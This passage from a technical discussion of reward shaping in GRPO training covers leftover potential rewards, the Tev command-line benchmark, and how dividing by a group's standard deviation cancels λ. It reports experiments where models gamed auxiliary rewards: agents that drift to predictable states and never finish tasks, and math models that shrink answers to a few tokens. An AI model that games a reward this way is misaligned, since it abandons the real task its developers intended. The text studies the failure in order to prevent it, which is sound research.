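Singh and colleagues tested what happens when such help is scarce, using problems so hard that 89% of groups had identical outcomes, nearly all failures. Ordinary GRPO gained 2.6 points on average over three runs, while GRPO with their segment credit lost 1.7. The credit summed to zero within each solution, so this did not test leftover potential, and three runs are few. The result does show that giving some signal to groups with identical outcomes is not enough. Their estimates of progress were probably poor on these problems, since even the continuations rarely succeeded.

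### *Tev*: a reward for unfinished work

The clearest case for leftover potential comes from *Tev*, which trains language models on long command-line tasks. In one task, the model must rebuild a retail database from six months of messy files. A program generates the correct result first and then damages the input files, so it can check every intermediate stage against a known answer.

The potential is a weighted sum of the scores for these stages, between 0 and 1. Each stage counts for no more than the lowest score among itself and the stages it depends on. A correct summary built from a wrong table therefore earns nothing. The potential is 1 exactly when the strict final check would accept the work. The reward for an attempt is

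R = 1 (if the model submits and passes) + λΦ(s_N), with λ = 0.25.

An attempt that runs out of turns or tokens without submitting still receives λΦ(s_N). Even a complete solution earns only 0.25 if the model never submits it.

The designers give up policy invariance so that the model can still learn from groups in which every attempt fails. To check how much the leftover could add, they examined 24 groups of eight attempts at the database task, half from an untrained 27-billion-parameter model and half from a trained one. No attempt passed, so the model would have learned nothing from the pass-or-fail reward. The final potentials differed within every group, ranging from 0.05 to 1. In one group from the trained model, one attempt built a complete database but did not submit it.

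A passing attempt earns 1.25 and a failing one at most 0.25, so no single failure outranks a success. The comparison is less clear for policies that succeed only some of the time. Suppose policy 1 passes with probability p₁ and policy 2 with the higher probability p₂, and let φ₁ and φ₂ be the average potentials at which their failures end. The difference in expected reward is

```text
E₁ − E₂ = (p₁ − p₂)(1 + λ) + λ[(1 − p₁)φ₁ − (1 − p₂)φ₂]
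```

The worst case has φ₁ = 1 and φ₂ = 0. Policy 1 can then come out ahead only if

p₂ − p₁ < λ(1 − p₁)/(1 + λ) ≤ λ/(1 + λ) = 0.2,

which matches the earlier threshold for gambling partial progress on a proof. A policy that never passes but always ends at potential 0.98 has an expected reward of 0.245. One that passes 19% of the time and otherwise ends with nothing has 0.2375. The bound is reassuring for tasks that a model usually solves, but on hard theorems the whole range of realistic success rates may lie below 0.2. All-fail groups are most common on those theorems, so the leftover could do the most damage where designers most want it.

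*Tev* combines the leftover with credit for each turn. A turn's credit is the reward from that turn onwards, minus the group's average at the same turn number. In a failed attempt, this measures the progress still to come, relative to the other attempts. Suppose attempt B closes a gap on each of its first two turns and none on the third, while C closes none. With λ = 1, B's returns are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and C's are all 0. Subtracting the average at each turn gives B credits of +1/3, +1/6 and 0. Subtracting a single average over all six turns would give B's third turn −1/6, because less reward remains at the end of an attempt.

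The designers compared several rewards using a 9-billion-parameter model, testing each on 18 tasks with five attempts per task:

| Training reward | Average score | Attempts that solved the task | Tasks solved within five attempts | GPU-hours per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.25 | 6% | 6% | |
| Pass or fail only | 0.25 | 6% | 6% | 16.7 |
| Progress, averaged by turn number | 0.29 | 7% | 11% | 9.0 |
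| Progress, one average for all turns | 0.28 | 6% | 6% | 10.9 |
| The potential itself, paid every turn | 0.29 | 6% | 6% | 9.7 |

Progress rewards raised the average score and reduced the compute needed for each training step, probably because the program had fewer uninformative groups to discard and replace. The evidence that they increased the number of complete solutions is weak, because 11% of 18 tasks is two tasks and 6% is one. All runs used the same random seed, and the designers never tuned λ. Giving the potential itself as a reward on every turn led to longer attempts, more of which ran out of context before the model submitted, as one would expect from a reward for remaining in promising states.

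The comparison lacks a version with per-turn credit and a terminal potential of zero, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from the leftover and how much from using the potential as a baseline. *Tev* also contains no formal proofs. Its potential relies on a known answer, which a prover doesn't have for a theorem it can't yet prove.

### Dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ

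A designer who keeps leftover potential might choose a small λ to limit the damage. Standard GRPO removes this control in all-fail groups, as it does for a small timeout penalty. If the kernel reward is 0 for every attempt, attempt i has reward λΦ_i, apart from a shared constant, and its advantage is

```text
[λΦ_i − mean(λΦ)] / std(λΦ)  =  [Φ_i − mean(Φ)] / std(Φ)
```

*Calculus on MDPs* points out that multiplying a reward function by a positive constant never changes which policies are optimal. But dividing by each group's standard deviation scales different groups by different amounts, so even the smallest differences among failures come to count about as much as the difference between a proof and a failure.

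For example, take three failed attempts at the sketch that closed two gaps, one gap and none:

| λ | Advantage of the best failure, with division | Without division |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.22 | +0.33 |
| 0.25 | +1.22 | +0.083 |
| 0.01 | +1.22 | +0.0033 |

In a group with one proof and two failures, the kernel reward alone gives the proof +1.41 with division by the group's standard deviation and +0.67 without it. With division, closing two gaps in a group of failures therefore gets almost as much reinforcement as completing the proof, even at λ = 0.01. Programs add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, and λ matters again only when the reward differences are about as small as that constant or when other rewards vary more.

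Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested the effects of this amplification on agents performing household tasks described in text. Each attempt allowed up to 50 steps, and success earned a reward of 10. At each step, the agent also predicted features of its next observation, such as its location. The potential was the accuracy of this prediction, and each step earned λ times the change in accuracy, with λ = 0.1. Over an attempt, these rewards could sum to at most 0.1 in either direction, or 1% of the reward for success.

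The program compared the rewards of single steps, so it never used the sum. It pooled the rewards of up to 200 steps from each group of four attempts and divided by their standard deviation. With 200 values, one unusual step can get an advantage of up to about 14, whereas comparing four whole attempts could give at most 1.5. In all-fail groups, Wang measured advantages between 5 and 9 in size.

Training collapsed at all three model sizes. The 1.7-billion-parameter model reached zero success at training step 30, the 8-billion model at step 65 and the 4-billion model at step 85. The two larger models improved at first, peaking at about 41% and 34%. All three ended up predicting their observations perfectly, using all 50 steps and never completing a task. This is close to the behavior in the old puzzle that the title refers to, about why an agent that minimizes surprise does not just sit in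 a dark room.

Lowering λ didn't help. At 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, the 4-billion-parameter model finished with a success rate of 0% or 1%, compared with 49.5% without the prediction reward, and the largest advantages showed no trend with λ. Gradually reducing λ to zero during training also failed unless the reduction finished while the model was still improving. Removing the division after a model had collapsed did not restore its performance.

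*The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (Yu, 2026) found the same amplification with a much simpler reward, a plain length penalty that isn't derived from a potential. A 1.5-billion-parameter model solved school mathematics problems and lost up to λ points for long answers. In an all-fail group, the shortest wrong answer got the highest score, and the model's answers shrank to a few tokens. Accuracy fell from about 72% to between 0% and 8% at λ = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.

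Wang and Yu also ran their experiments with one component removed at a time. The table gives final success rates for the 4-billion-parameter model on Wang's household tasks and for λ = 0.3 on Yu's mathematics problems.

| Training | Household tasks | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Extra reward, with division | 1.0% | 8.0% |
| Extra reward, with division, all-fail groups dropped | 39.6% | 75.4% |
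| Extra reward, without division | 51.6% | 71.8% |
| No extra reward, with division | 49.5% | |
| No extra reward, without division | 52.6% | |

Removing the division prevented the collapse in both cases. On the household tasks, the model without the division did about as well with the prediction reward as without it, so removing the division stopped the reward from doing harm but did not make it useful. Dropping all-fail groups also prevented the collapse. Yu dropped all-correct groups too.

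Dropping these groups works only if the program identifies them by the kernel reward or its equivalent. Many training programs discard groups whose rewards are all equal, and an extra reward makes the rewards of failures unequal. When Yu filtered on the combined reward, almost all the all-fail groups passed through and accuracy ended at 4.0%. *Tev* keeps the leftover solely to let such groups through. Letting them through can therefore rescue training or ruin it, depending on what the extra reward makes the model do when it fails.

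### How far the warning applies to provers

Wang's potential scores the model's own predictions, so a state's potential changes with the policy, and the 1999 theorem does not cover it. An agent can also raise the score by moving to predictable states, which has nothing to do with the task. A potential computed from Lean's goals is harder to influence in this way. The experiment combined a nonzero terminal potential with credit for single steps, and no run set the last potential to zero, so it can't show how much of the harm came from the leftover. Most of the runs that isolate a cause used one random seed, and all the main comparisons used models from one family.

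To separate the effect of noise from that of exploitation, Wang replaced the prediction scores with random potentials that varied as much from step to step but that the model could not influence. Success dropped to 23.4%, about half the normal rate, without the permanent collapse. Amplified noise thus did considerable harm by itself, and a score that the model could manipulate did more. Collapse also depended on the estimator. Three methods that do not divide by a group's standard deviation, including PPO, did not collapse under the same prediction reward, but another group-based method that does divide by it did.

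*Tev* discusses this study and accepts that λ cancels in all-fail groups, but considers its own reward safe because it measures exact progress towards a known answer. Its advantage formula includes the division, but its description of the training recipe mentions only subtracting the mean, in which case λ would still matter. Yu's other tests support the idea that the reward's content is decisive. Favouring long wrong answers, or wrong answers in the right format, caused no collapse in single runs of 40 steps, presumably because neither shortcut stops the model from giving an answer.

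Minus the number of open goals is closer to the dangerous kind of reward. Suppose four attempts at a theorem fail. Two give up with the original goal open, one ends with two open goals, and one splits the theorem into five and proves none of them. If training keeps the leftover, their advantages are:

| Open goals at the end | Advantage with division | Without division, potential × 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
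| 1 | +0.76 | +0.013 |
| 1 | +0.76 | +0.013 |
| 2 | +0.15 | +0.003 |
| 5 | −1.68 | −0.028 |

Giving up scores best, much as the shortest wrong answer did in Yu's experiment. Multiplying the potential by 0.01 leaves the middle column unchanged, so on a theorem the model never proves, a smaller potential no longer protects attempts that split the goal. No published run has tested this case in Lean.
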